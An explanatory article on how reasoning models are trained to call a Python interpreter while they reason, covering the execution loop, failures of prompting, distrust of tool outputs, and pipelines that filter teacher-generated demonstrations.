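# How reasoning models are taught to call a code interpreter while they reason

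## What happens when a model calls a code interpreter while it reasons?

In tool-integrated reasoning, a language model solves problems by alternating between writing prose and running programs. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its final answer. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for its Claude models, lists what a chain of thought contains: a restatement of the question, attempts at a solution, checks on intermediate results, and approaches the model abandons. Special markers usually separate the chain of thought from the answer.

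Reasoning in prose works well for planning a solution but badly for long computation. A model that multiplies two eight-digit numbers in words has to predict every digit, and one mistake spoils whatever follows. A model that works through two thousand cases in words uses tokens on each one and may lose its place. A code interpreter can do this computation instead. It is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, that runs the Python a model writes and returns the printed output or error message. *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a ByteDance project, lists geometry, precise calculation and complex equations as areas where long textual reasoning struggles and an interpreter helps. Many reasoning models rarely call an interpreter in mid-thought unless trained to, and developers often train them on worked examples whose reasoning already contains code and its results.

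### The loop

A language model cannot run anything. It emits text, and a separate program, the one that serves the model, watches that text for a signal. In the set-up of Feng and colleagues the prompt tells the model to put code between a pair of tags, and one cycle goes like this:

1. The model writes reasoning in prose, then an opening tag and a Python program.
2. It writes the closing tag. The serving program detects that tag and pauses generation.
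3. The serving program extracts the code and sends it to the sandbox, which runs it.
4. Whatever comes back goes into a second pair of tags at the end of the text so far.
5. Generation resumes from the longer text, and the model writes either another program or a final answer.

The interpreter may return an error message. Feng and colleagues pass these messages to the model on purpose, so that it has something to correct in its next program. After each pause, the server processes only the new output, because it has kept its internal computations for the earlier text. The cycle ends when the model gives a final answer or the attempt reaches a cap, and caps vary widely. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) allowed 15 calls per problem in its evaluations, while *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allowed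 128.

Li and colleagues write the loop down compactly. Let $P$ be the problem, $\pi$ the model and $\mathcal{E}$ the executor. At step $t$ the model produces a piece of text $n_t$ and a program $p_t$, the executor returns an output $o_t$, and all three join the record:

$$(n_t, p_t) = \pi(P \oplus \tau_{t-1}), \qquad o_t = \mathcal{E}(p_t), \qquad \tau_t = \tau_{t-1} \oplus n_t \oplus p_t \oplus o_t$$

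Here $\oplus$ means joining texts end to end, and the trajectory $\tau$ is the full record of text, program and output, repeated until the answer. Each new step depends on the whole record before it, so an output can affect only what comes after it. If the fifth output contradicts the first paragraph, that paragraph stays where it is and the model has to write the correction as new text. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of agents that reason and act, further split each step into the probability of a thought given the history and the probability of an action given the history and that thought. The program is therefore conditioned on the prose just before it, including any mistakes.

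### Counting necklaces

Cheng and colleagues print a lightly abridged trajectory that shows the loop on a problem from BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition questions. The problem is to count the necklaces of 16 beads, each red or blue, that have no three consecutive beads of the same colour. Necklaces that match after a rotation or a flip count as the same.

By Burnside's lemma, the standard method, the number of different necklaces equals the average, over all symmetries, of the number of colourings each symmetry leaves unchanged. The ring's 32 symmetries are 16 rotations (including the one that moves nothing) and 16 reflections. A rotation by $k$ places leaves a colouring unchanged only if the colouring repeats with period $d$, the greatest common divisor of 16 and $k$. So for the rotations, we need to count the valid rings of length 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Eight of the reflections have an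 axis through two opposite beads, and the other eight through two opposite gaps.

The model wrote that plan in prose and left the counts in the third column to code.

| Symmetries | How many | Colourings each leaves unchanged | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations, period 16 | 1 | 2206 | 2206 |
| Rotations, period 8 | 1 | 46 | 46 |
| Rotations, period 4 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Rotations, period 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
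| Rotations, period 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Reflections through beads | 8 | 42 | 336 |
| Reflections through gaps | 8 | 26 | 208 |

The first program checked every colouring of each length and printed the five rotation counts. The count for a four-bead ring can be confirmed by hand. Of its 16 colourings, two use a single colour and eight have three beads of one colour and one of the other, which leaves 6. The second program printed the two reflection counts, 42 and 26. The rotations add up to 2272 and the reflections to 544, and (2272 + 544)/32 = 88, the correct answer.

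The model then wrote a third program that stored all 2206 valid colourings in a list, and a fourth that grouped together those that can be rotated or reflected into one another. The fourth program found 88 groups without using Burnside's lemma. The model made five more calls to check the ring counts by other methods.

Cheng and colleagues compare this run with one by Qwen3-30B-Thinking-2507, the model they trained theirs from. It chose the same lemma, did the counting in prose and got 2420/32 = 75.625. The number of necklaces must be a whole number, so at least one count was wrong. The model then made its only call to the code interpreter, but the program reused the assumptions from the prose. One line gave all 16 reflections the same count, although the correct count is 42 for half of them and 26 for the rest. Integer division dropped the .625, and the model answered 75.

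*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the general limit behind this failure, which is that an interpreter executes a wrong program exactly as written and so doesn't catch errors in translating the problem into code. The successful run had some protection against such errors, because its code enumerated colourings directly from the rule in the question and its fourth call reached 88 by a separate method. Cheng and colleagues picked the two runs as an illustration, so the pair doesn't show how often either pattern occurs.

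### Persistent sandboxes and fresh ones

The fourth necklace program worked on a list that the third had made. That requires a stateful sandbox, which keeps variables, imports and functions from one call to the next, as a Jupyter notebook does between cells. A stateless sandbox starts empty at every call, so each program must include everything it needs. The ReTool prompt, which *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) reproduces, specifies complete scripts with all necessary imports, which suits a stateless sandbox. The equations above need a small change in the stateful case, because an output then depends on earlier programs as well as the current one. Cheng and colleagues add the contents of the sandbox to the state of the process, alongside the problem and the history.

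The check in the fourth call would have been feasible with stateless execution, though they write that it would not. A fresh sandbox could have run through the 65,536 possible colourings again in about a second. Persistence saves the model from writing the enumeration a second time, which would use more tokens and could introduce a mistake.

The benefits of keeping state between calls add up on longer tasks. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) reports that, over ten runs of a data-analysis task on deceptive reviews, stateless execution produced 1,213 errors and a persistent kernel produced 91. The context per iteration was also 3.9 times as long with stateless execution. Most of the errors came from undefined variables and conflicting definitions, so the error count partly reflects the model writing notebook-style code for a sandbox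 that kept no state between calls.

Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *I-PTC*, found more mixed results on 240 simulated requests such as scheduling and shopping. GPT 5.4's pass rate rose from 71.5% with a fresh sandbox per call to 80.0% with a persistent notebook. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 83%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 83.9% to 80.6%. All three used fewer tokens with the notebook. The notebook version also added on-demand documentation and self-correcting tool descriptions, so the gains can't be attributed to persistence alone.

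### The training vocabulary

A rollout is one sampled attempt at a problem. Models pick tokens partly at random, so two rollouts on the same problem can end differently. Pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt, which evaluators estimate by averaging over many. Pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. Cheng and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Thinking without tools scored 54.3% on BeyondAIME at pass@1 and 66% at pass@4. Majority voting grades only the most frequent answer from several attempts, and can give a higher score than pass@1. NVIDIA's *Inference with gpt-oss-120b using stateful Python code execution* (2025) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model averaged 96.46% per attempt on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and scored 100% by majority vote over 16 attempts.

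Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts a model's weights so that it assigns higher probability to the tokens of demonstrations, which are trajectories chosen as training examples. For tool use, developers usually don't train the model to predict the interpreter's output. In distillation, a student model learns from demonstrations produced by a teacher, usually a stronger model. In rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT), developers sample many attempts, discard those that fail some check, and fine-tune on the rest. Li and colleagues did this with 820 mathematics problems, discarding wrong answers and also correct ones that used the interpreter badly.

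Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations when answers can be checked. The model attempts a problem, a checker compares its final answer with the known answer, and the training algorithm makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable and those of failed attempts less probable. Feng and colleagues give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, with no extra reward for code that runs. Li and colleagues use GRPO, a variant that scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem, so a correct answer counts for more when most attempts fail.

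### From program-aided prompting to tools inside the thinking

Language models used code interpreters before reasoning models existed. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) used a few examples to prompt a language model to write its solution as a program, which a Python interpreter ran to compute the answer. Program of Thoughts took a similar approach that year. According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), the two differ mainly in whether their prompts are specific to each benchmark or generic. In both, the solution was a program, but in *ToRA*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) used solutions that alternated between prose, code and output, as they do today. They had GPT-4 solve school and competition problems in this format, kept about 16,000 trajectories with correct answers and no tool errors, and fine-tuned smaller open models on them. A version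 with 7 billion parameters scored 44.6% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and 36.8% without the prose steps. Each exchange was limited to three executions and 2,048 tokens, whereas Cheng and colleagues now allow 80,000 tokens.

Current models make their calls inside the chain of thought. According to Anthropic, a Claude model pauses its response when it calls a tool, then continues the same response once it has the result. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* gives the example of a question about whether sales of 150 units at $50 beat the monthly average. Without interleaved thinking, the model reasons only at the start, then calls the calculator and the database and answers. With it, the model writes a new thought after the calculator returns 7,500 and another after the database returns 5,200. Anthropic shows users at most a summary of this reasoning, so outsiders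 cannot study the raw text. They can study the raw reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) confirms that tool calls may form part of the chain.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes more fully than most papers how a model's reasoning is kept between tool calls. The company's earlier model R1 dropped its reasoning from the context when a second message arrived. Under that rule, the model had to reason through the whole problem again after every tool result. V3.2 keeps its reasoning while only tool results come in. When the user sends a new message, it drops the reasoning but keeps the tool calls and their results. Agent frameworks that pass tool results to the model as user messages, such as Roo Code and Terminus, therefore lose much of the benefit.

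For coding problems, DeepSeek-AI's instructions let the model run code up to 20 times while it thinks. They tell it to make its first call early, to use code instead of verbal reasoning wherever possible, and to make no calls in the final solution. DeepSeek-AI reports that the instructions alone only occasionally produced the intended kind of trajectory, so the reinforcement learning that followed had few such examples to build on. That training included 5,908 interpreter tasks from mathematics, logic and data science, with a Jupyter notebook as the sandbox.

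## Why do reasoning models ignore an interpreter they have been given?

The loop begins only when the model writes the tag that opens a program. Reasoning models trained only on prose seldom write that tag, even when the prompt describes the interpreter and asks for code.

### Prompts that failed

Li, Xue and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) report in *START* that models ignored the interpreter when the team tried to collect training examples. They tried three kinds of prompt: a direct request to combine reasoning in words with programs, detailed instructions for using the tool, and worked demonstrations to imitate. The detailed instructions were adapted from Search-o1, a project in which similar instructions had led a reasoning model to search the web. None of the prompts got QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, or DeepSeek-R1 to call the interpreter during its long reasoning.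 OpenAI's o1-mini failed too, though the team could read only a summary of its reasoning.

A revised version of *START* gives tool-use rates for QwQ-32B-Preview and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's output. With the direct prompt, both models used the tool in 0% of cases. With the detailed prompt, they used it in 3.3% and 2.4% of cases, respectively. Inserting a prefix into the reasoning raised both rates to 100%, partly because the prefix ends with the marker that opens a Python block.

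The finding about R1 looks less secure. Li, Tang and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, wrote their own prompt and got R1 to produce code on 50 of 100 mathematics problems. The two studies used different prompts and different problems, so R1's complete failure in the first may be due more to that study's prompts than to R1.

Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, also had some success with prompting R1 to write solutions with code, which they collected. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B would have been a cheaper source, but it struggled to follow the instructions in the same prompt. They don't report how often either model followed them.

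Newer models behave similarly. Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen3 models a Python tool and ran 400 attempts with each on BeyondAIME.

| Model | Accuracy without the tool | Accuracy with the tool | Calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.3% | 50.3% | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.0% | 58.0% | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 51.3% | 39.5% | 1.38 |

The 4B thinking model made about 28 calls in all. The 30B thinking model made at most one, so its late call on the necklace problem was rare. Both models lost accuracy. The instruct model, which lacks the long chain of thought, did use the tool but also lost accuracy.

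A model can reason at length and still use tools. In the same kind of sandbox, Cheng and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b called the interpreter on 99.7% of problems. MiniMax-M2.7, another open reasoning model, called it on 66.4% and scored within about a point of gpt-oss-120b on three competition benchmarks. Skipping the interpreter on a third of the problems evidently did MiniMax-M2.7 little harm, so a low call rate is a fault only where the model would have done better with code.

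### What the prompts run up against

The same models write programs readily once a prefix has started one for them, so the failures don't come from an inability to write code. Li, Xue and colleagues suspect that training that rewards only solving the problem weakens a model's ability to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on long chains of thought copied from another model has this effect.

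The second version has somewhat better support. R1, which produced the reasoning, followed a prompt that its student could not follow. But R1 has 671 billion parameters and the student 32 billion, so size could also explain the difference. Neither team reports a test of instruction following on other tasks, or of the same model before and after its reasoning training. The closest comparison is in the table above, between two Qwen3 models of the same size, only one of which was trained to think at length. The thinking model made essentially no calls, and the instruct model made 1.38 per attempt. This result is consistent with reasoning training weakening instruction following, but also with it only giving the model a habit of doing everything in prose.

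Cheng and colleagues favour the explanation that the model has no reliable policy for when to switch from reasoning to computation, or for how to use the result in its reasoning. The instruct model's results support the second part, because it called the tool and still lost 11.8 points. The first part is harder to test, because saying that a model has no rule for calling the tool is close to saying that it doesn't call it. The explanation does suggest that examples should work where instructions fail, and they did. After fine-tuning on 16,000 of gpt-oss-120b's trajectories, the 4B model averaged 29.3 calls per attempt. Examples would probably also fix weak instruction following, though, so this doesn't settle which explanation is right.

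The same paper also proposes that the tool prompt itself disturbs the reasoning. This would explain the lost accuracy but not the missing calls. The 30B thinking model made at most one call in 400 attempts, so bad programs can't explain its eight-point drop, and the added text about the tool is the most likely cause. Eight points is 32 attempts, more than chance would usually produce. The 4B model's four-point drop could be chance, but its score also fell from 68.8% to 58.3% on the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament when it had the tool.

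Chen and colleagues saw something similar in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that had no tool. Adding an instruction to reason step by step and put the answer in a box lowered its score on AIME 2024 from 39.33% to 33.33%. If they sampled five attempts per problem, as they did for their main results, the difference is nine attempts in 150, which is weak evidence on its own.

So the prompt probably does some harm. Cheng and colleagues argue that thinking models are fragile in a way that ordinary instruct models are not, but in their own table the instruct model lost the most. Its loss might come from the prompt or from the calls it made, and the table can't separate the two. A control prompt of the same length on an unrelated subject would show whether the tool description does the damage or whether any extra text would.

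More than one of these explanations may be true of the same model. Models trained to reason at length without tools rarely start a program, and the evidence for this is much stronger than the evidence for why it happens.

### Code that arrives after the work is done

A model that calls the interpreter may still not rely on it. Li, Tang and colleagues named two such faults in R1. In *delayed code computation*, the model works through a heavy calculation in prose and then writes a program to check it. In *code result distrust*, the model receives an output and then verifies it by hand.

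The researchers measured the first fault in a 32B model fine-tuned on 800 solutions from R1. They had the language model DeepSeek-V3 sort the 32B model's programs into those that computed something new and those that checked something already derived. Checks made up 68.2%. Elsewhere the paper gives 82.4% without explaining the difference, but either way most of the code confirmed work the model had already done in words. The model presumably picked up the habit from R1's solutions. A second model, trained on examples that the researchers had edited to discourage both faults, used 51.1% of its code for calculation.

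An independent program can catch a slip in the prose, so checking is sometimes useful. But the model then does the calculation twice, and the prose version takes more tokens. On one 2023 AIME problem involving two volumes, Li, Tang and colleagues saved about 5,000 tokens by steering R1 away from calculating by hand and from rechecking the program's arithmetic, and the answer stayed correct. Code written after the prose is also a weaker check if it relies on the same assumptions, as happened in the failed necklace run.

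*Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) found that several models trained to use tools still reached many of their final answers by reasoning in words, not from an interpreter's output. The model from Li, Tang and colleagues wrote 40 lines of code per problem, ReTool wrote 261, and the paper's own model, trained to do most of its reasoning in code, wrote 349. Line counts are a rough guide, because a model that must send a complete script each time, as ReTool's prompt requires, repeats code from earlier scripts.

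### Doubting a correct result

Li, Xue and colleagues print a trajectory that shows a model's distrust of its interpreter. The problem, from AIME 2024, asks for the least prime $p$ such that $p^2$ divides $n^4+1$ for some positive integer $n$, and then for the least $m$ such that $p^2$ divides $m^4+1$. The model's first program failed with a syntax error, but its second printed the correct values, $p = 17$ and $m = 110$.

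The model then tried to confirm by hand that $17^2 = 289$ divides $110^4 + 1 = 146{,}410{,}001$. It guessed a quotient of 506,613, multiplied back and got 146,411,157, which is too large by 1,156. It took this as a sign that the program might be wrong. But 1,156 is four times 289, so the guess was four too high and 289 does divide the number. The model missed this, and its division led it on a long detour back through the theory of which primes could work before it confirmed 110, the right answer, by reducing step by step modulo 289.

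In other cases the model keeps its own wrong answer. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for $a^2$, where $a$ is the smallest distance from the origin to the curve $y = \frac{1}{2}x^2 - 9$. The model's reasoning gave 18 and its program gave the correct answer, 17, which is reached at $x = 4$, $y = -1$. The model answered 18. The two faults may reinforce each other here, because a model that works out a number in prose before calling the interpreter already has an answer it can keep when the output disagrees. A model that called the interpreter first would not.

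Xu and colleagues had a language model audit more than 32,000 attempts by open models that had learned tool use through reinforcement learning. In 40% to 60% of the wrong answers, the model's reasoning contradicted the program's output. In over half of the contradictions, the model followed its own reasoning. The researchers call a case "Tool Ignored" when the output was right but the model still answered wrongly. These cases made up at least 15% of errors for each of four models on each of four test sets.

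Counting only wrong answers makes trusting one's own reasoning over a program look worse than it is, because when a model rightly overrules a faulty program, the attempt tends to end up among the correct answers. The 15% figure for "Tool Ignored" may also be an overestimate. The auditing model is told to judge only whether the program's result was correct, not whether the reasoning model disregarded it, so it could count attempts in which the program's intermediate output was correct and the model later made an unrelated mistake.

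Some prompts also encourage the model to distrust the interpreter. The prompt for SimpleTIR, one of the audited systems, describes the execution result as only auxiliary and leaves the model free to believe it or not. Such wording can't be the main cause, because ReTool's prompt has no such line, yet the remedy that Xu and colleagues propose helped the 32B version of ReTool more than it helped any other model.

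### Deciding when to believe the output

Their remedy works while the model is running and involves no training. Whenever the model finishes a program, a monitor computes a confidence score from the probabilities the model assigned while writing it. For a program of $n$ tokens $c_1, \dots, c_n$, the score is

$$\mathcal{C} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \max p(c_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

where $\max p(c_i)$ is the highest probability the model gave to any candidate token at position $i$. This is a geometric mean, which low values pull down more than they would an ordinary average. If the score is 0.96 or more, the monitor inserts a sentence into the reasoning saying that the code deserves confidence and its result should be believed. Below 0.96, it inserts one suggesting that the model improve the code or reconsider its approach.

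Average accuracy over five mathematics test sets rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points for the eight models tried. ReTool-32B gained the most, from 61.7% to 69.2%. SimpleTIR-7B's gains were uneven across the test sets, at 16.6 points on Minerva and between 1.1 and 3.3 points on the other four.

The results also show that a model should not be taught to trust its tools unconditionally. Accuracy dropped when Xu and colleagues set the threshold so low that the model was always told to believe the output, and also when they set it so high that the model was always told to reconsider. Thresholds from 0.93 to 0.98 worked about equally well. This agrees with how Li, Tang and colleagues edited their training examples. They discouraged the model from redoing Python's arithmetic, which is reliable, but left it free to question whether the program matched the problem.

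The confidence score is a rough way to make that second judgement. Xu and colleagues found that it rises with the quality of the reasoning before the program, as rated by a separate scoring model. But the score averages over the whole program, so a single uncertain token affects it less as the program gets longer. One token at 0.5 among nine at 0.99 gives a score of about 0.92, and the monitor prompts the model to reconsider. Among ninety-nine at 0.99, the same token gives a score of about 0.98, and the monitor prompts the model to trust the result.

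## How are demonstrations drawn from a strong teacher, and which ones are kept?

Prompts seldom get a reasoning model to run a program, so developers usually collect demonstrations from a teacher. The teacher attempts many problems, and the developers keep the attempts that pass certain checks.

### A pipeline with two checks

In early 2025, Chen and colleagues used one of the simplest of these pipelines to build STILL-3-Tool-32B, a version of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B that uses an interpreter. They began with 90,000 mathematics questions from competitions and public datasets. To make the answers easy to check, they left out proofs, multiple-choice questions, multi-part questions, and any whose answer a program could not read as a number. They also had a small model, Qwen-7B-Instruct, attempt the questions, and removed those it solved too often or never.

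R1 received 3,000 of these questions with a prompt that required code wherever a step needed calculation or checking. At each of these steps, R1 had to explain its reasoning in prose, write a Python block, show the block's output in a separate block, and connect the output to the next step. It also had to compare each result with its initial hypothesis and resolve any discrepancy before continuing.

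The team kept a response only if it contained a code snippet and its final answer was correct. About 800 responses passed both checks and became the training set.

The instruction about hypotheses is to use code to check reasoning, which encourages the delayed code computation that Li, Tang and colleagues saw in R1's solutions. Neither filtering check removes such responses.

### Did anyone run the code?

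Chen and colleagues describe no step that runs R1's programs. Their prompt has R1 write the output blocks, and the two checks apply only after the response is complete. Read literally, this means R1 predicted what its programs would print. But R1 may have received real results, because the format comes from earlier projects such as ToRA, in which the serving program stops the model at the output marker and inserts the real result. Chen and colleagues do mention giving the model the code's results when they describe a cheaper method that generates examples with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The literal reading fits their description of R1 better, but the description doesn't settle the question.

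Imagined outputs can be badly wrong. Cheng and colleagues print an example from a model they fine-tuned only on trajectories with tools and tested without a sandbox. The problem concerns the smallest positive integer that is not a sum of exactly 7,263 terms, each a power of two with a plus or minus sign. The model looked for a pattern with fewer terms. It wrote a program for four terms and made up an output in which 31 was impossible, but 16 + 8 + 8 − 1 = 31. For five terms it made up an output in which 63 was impossible, but 32 + 16 + 8 + 8 − 1 = 63. Both made-up outputs matched a formula the model had already guessed. It then repeated nearly identical lines more than 1,500 times until it reached the token limit.

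R1 is much stronger than this model, and the answer check would remove many attempts spoiled by an invented output. But an attempt with a wrong output can pass the check if the error doesn't affect the answer. A demonstration like that trains the student to ignore its interpreter, a fault that Xu and colleagues found in many wrong answers.

Even if the teacher guessed its programs' outputs accurately, it would rarely write an error message or an unexpected number, so the student would see few examples of repairing code or revising its reasoning. If the developers also train on the output text instead of masking it, the student learns to invent results. Developers could catch most of these problems by rerunning every stored program and comparing the real output with the recorded one, which takes very little compute compared with generating the text.

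At test time, the student trained on the 800 examples averaged 81.67% on AIME 2024 when an interpreter ran its code. When its code was not run, it averaged 73.33%, not far above the 70.42% of the model it started from.

### The price of a kept example

A teacher's attempts cost money whether or not they pass. If a fraction $P(\text{code})$ of attempts contain code, and a fraction $P(\text{correct} \mid \text{code})$ of those reach the right answer, then

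$$\text{attempts per kept example} = \frac{1}{P(\text{code}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{code})}$$

In a hypothetical case, the teacher writes code in 40% of its attempts, and half of those are correct. One in five attempts is then kept, so collecting 800 examples takes about 4,000 attempts. If a better prompt raises the share with code to 80%, the number of attempts halves. If the teacher writes code only 2% of the time, each kept example takes about 100 attempts.

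The correctness rate has to come from attempts that use code, because it may differ from the teacher's overall accuracy. If the teacher in the invented case were right 70% of the time overall, a developer using that figure would plan for 3.6 attempts per example instead of five and run out of budget early.

Chen and colleagues don't report how many times R1 attempted each question. If it made one attempt at each, keeping 800 of the 3,000 is a yield of 27%, or 3.75 attempts per example kept. They found R1 too expensive to use at a larger scale, so they also used a cheaper method, injecting a prefix into the smaller model's reasoning.

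The formula gives an average, but the yield varies widely between problems. If the teacher's yield were 60% on an easy problem and 6% on a hard one, ten attempts at each would produce, on average, six demonstrations of the easy problem and fewer than one of the hard one. Filtering for correct answers therefore fills the training set with problems that are easy for the teacher, unless the developers remove the easy problems, cap the examples per problem or make more attempts at the hard ones.

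### What the two checks let through

A response passes the first check if it has any code at all, even a program that only adds two small numbers. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of the NVIDIA team that won the AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize 2 competition. The team also began by prompting a model to solve problems with Python, but the code in the solutions they collected was often irrelevant or only repeated a calculation that the model had already done in prose.

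The answer check lets through lucky answers, where faulty reasoning happens to reach the right number. These make up a larger share of the kept solutions as the questions get harder. Suppose faulty reasoning reaches the right answer 5% of the time (an invented rate). If the teacher reasons soundly in 80% of its attempts at a problem, only about 1% of the kept solutions are lucky. If it reasons soundly in 5% of its attempts, almost half are. Lucky answers are also much more common when there are few answers to choose from, which is a good reason to leave out multiple-choice questions, as Chen and colleagues did. Moshkov and colleagues removed both multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions.

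Repetitive solutions also pass both checks, including those that find the answer early and then confirm it five times in prose and in code. The student trains on all of it and learns to keep verifying its answer after it has solved the problem.

### Rewriting solutions that have no code

For ReTool, Feng and colleagues avoided having to get a teacher to use tools by adding code to existing solutions. They took long solutions written entirely in prose from public collections such as Open-Thoughts and removed invalid ones with the help of human experts and R1. They then instructed a language model to replace hand calculations in each solution with code and its results wherever code would help, and to leave everything else unchanged, including failed attempts.

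They checked the format of the rewritten solutions, so that the serving software could reliably find the end of each program during later training, and dropped any solution whose final answer was wrong. They don't report the size of the resulting dataset. Two epochs of fine-tuning on it raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 40.9%, before any reinforcement learning. Some of that gain probably comes from the long reasoning in the examples, since the starting model was not a reasoning model.

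Here too, the model may have written the outputs itself. The rewriting prompt asks it to supply the execution results along with the code, and the published pipeline has no step that runs the programs. The risk of wrong outputs is smaller than with R1, because the value a program should print is often already in the original solution, whose answer the team had checked. But a program written to produce a known value will seldom fail. Feng and colleagues say that the model had no explicit training data for correcting its own code, which suggests that the demonstrations contained few, if any, error messages followed by repairs.

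Rewriting also limits what the examples can teach. The solution's logic must stay the same, so code appears only where someone working in prose would have calculated. A solver who had an interpreter from the start might have chosen a different method, such as trying every case. The student can learn to hand arithmetic to the interpreter, but it will see few solutions that would be impractical without a computer.

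Feng and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate 471 code snippets that the student wrote on AIME 2024 before reinforcement learning. Claude rated 86% of them as contributing meaningfully to the solution.

### Grading each program

Moshkov and colleagues wanted solutions in which code provides a shortcut, such as an exhaustive search or a numerical solver. Rewriting tends to miss such solutions. They had 540,000 problems from Art of Problem Solving, an online forum for competition mathematics, but R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B did not use code even when given direct instructions or worked examples.

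LIMO-Qwen-32B used code on about half of the problems. Moshkov and colleagues had expected this instruct model to keep its ability to follow instructions because it had received only a little fine-tuning on long reasoning. The result supports the idea that heavy reasoning training weakens instruction following, though the models compared also differ in other ways.

The team generated 1.2 million solutions with LIMO-Qwen-32B and had another model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, grade every program in them on two questions.

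- **Is the result new?** A program counts as verification if its result already appears in any form in the text before it, and otherwise as a novel calculation. The grader must choose verification when in doubt. In one of the prompt's examples, the solver has already found that the last three digits of $7^{999}$ are 143, and writes a program with a comment saying that it should print 143. This is verification. A program that computes the number of ways to choose 5 things from 51, which the text has not worked out, is novel.
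- **Does the code matter?** Solving a quadratic equation is trivial, because anyone could do it by hand. Solving four linear equations in four unknowns is moderate. Finding the shortest round trip through 11 cities by trying all 3,628,800 orders is significant.

The team kept a solution if at least one of its programs was novel and significant, or if more than half were novel and moderately significant. They also removed solutions with a wrong answer or no code. They limited each solution to two programs because this had helped in early experiments. These filters left 15,000 of the 1.2 million solutions.

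These grades don't measure whether the reasoning used the program's result. In the prompt's example of the 11 cities, the program prints a shortest distance of 251, but the text after it gives 291. In another example, a program lists integer solutions of $17x + 23y = 3284$, starting with $x = 20$, $y = 128$, but the text after it gives $x = 11$ and $y = 1$. The prompt grades the first program as significant and the second as moderate, with no comment on either mismatch. In a real solution, the answer check would catch many such cases, but not those where the ignored result did not affect the final answer.

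Fine-tuning QwQ-32B on the 15,000 examples was enough to change its behavior, which no prompt had done. The fine-tuned model produced 700,000 solutions, of which the team kept 260,000. They then trained their own 14-billion-parameter model on these and used it for a last round of generation and filtering, which brought the collection to 1.7 million.

After the first round, the team stopped filtering solutions by their grades for novelty and significance because doing so made the trained model worse. For QwQ-32B's solutions, they describe only the two filters that Chen and colleagues used, which require a correct answer and some code. They don't explain why the stricter filters hurt. Probably QwQ-32B had already learned from the 15,000 examples to use code well, so they removed more good solutions than bad ones. A rule against verification also throws away useful checks, such as the independent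 count in the necklace problem.

The training examples also limit how many programs a solution can run. For each problem, the team picked a random limit from one to eight and stated it in the prompt, and a message after each output gave the number of runs left. They discarded solutions that tried to exceed the limit. The trained model learned to stay within the limit it was given, so a developer can trade accuracy against computation without retraining.

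### A teacher that needs no persuading

By late 2025 developers had a teacher that used tools without special training. Du, Toshniwal and colleagues (2025), also at NVIDIA, generated the data for *Nemotron-Math* with gpt-oss-120b, which calls its interpreter on almost every problem. The first factor in the yield formula is therefore close to 1, and the yield depends almost entirely on correctness.

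The team spent more effort on choosing the problems. They combined the Art of Problem Solving questions with others from Math Stack Exchange and MathOverflow, two question-and-answer sites with more university-level material. The teacher then attempted each problem 16 times at low reasoning effort, eight times with Python and eight without. The team removed any problem the teacher solved in more than 80% of these attempts. This cut the Art of Problem Solving questions from 175,000 to 85,000 and the others from 651,000 to 262,000.

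For the 347,000 problems that remained, the teacher wrote eight solutions at each of three effort levels, with and without Python. After removing those that missed the reference answer, Du and colleagues had 7.5 million solutions. Their counts show how often the teacher was right on the forum problems, where each setting began with 680,000 attempts:

| Reasoning effort | Kept with Python | Kept without Python |
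|---|---|---|
| High | 466,000 (69%) | 438,000 (64%) |
| Medium | 401,000 (59%) | 354,000 (52%) |
| Low | 271,000 (40%) | 191,000 (28%) |

The interpreter helped the teacher most at low reasoning effort, where it added 12 percentage points, compared with 4 at high effort. A strong teacher that reasons for long enough can solve many of these problems without the interpreter, so a correct solution that contains code doesn't show that the code was needed.

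Filtering by answer also depends on having correct reference answers, and forum answers are often wrong or incomplete. Du and colleagues compared each forum answer with 16 high-effort solutions from the teacher and kept it if at least one solution agreed. Otherwise, or if the forum gave no answer, they used the teacher's most common answer. When they checked the replacements by hand, the teacher's answers were usually better.

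Under this rule, a wrong forum answer stays as the reference if even one wrong solution matches it, and the filter then keeps that solution and discards the correct ones. When the reference is the teacher's most common answer, the filter checks only that a solution agrees with that answer, so a mistake the teacher makes consistently passes. Moshkov and colleagues also used the most common answer as the reference for problems without a forum answer and for proofs they had converted into questions with answers, which together make up about 350,000 of their 540,000 problems.

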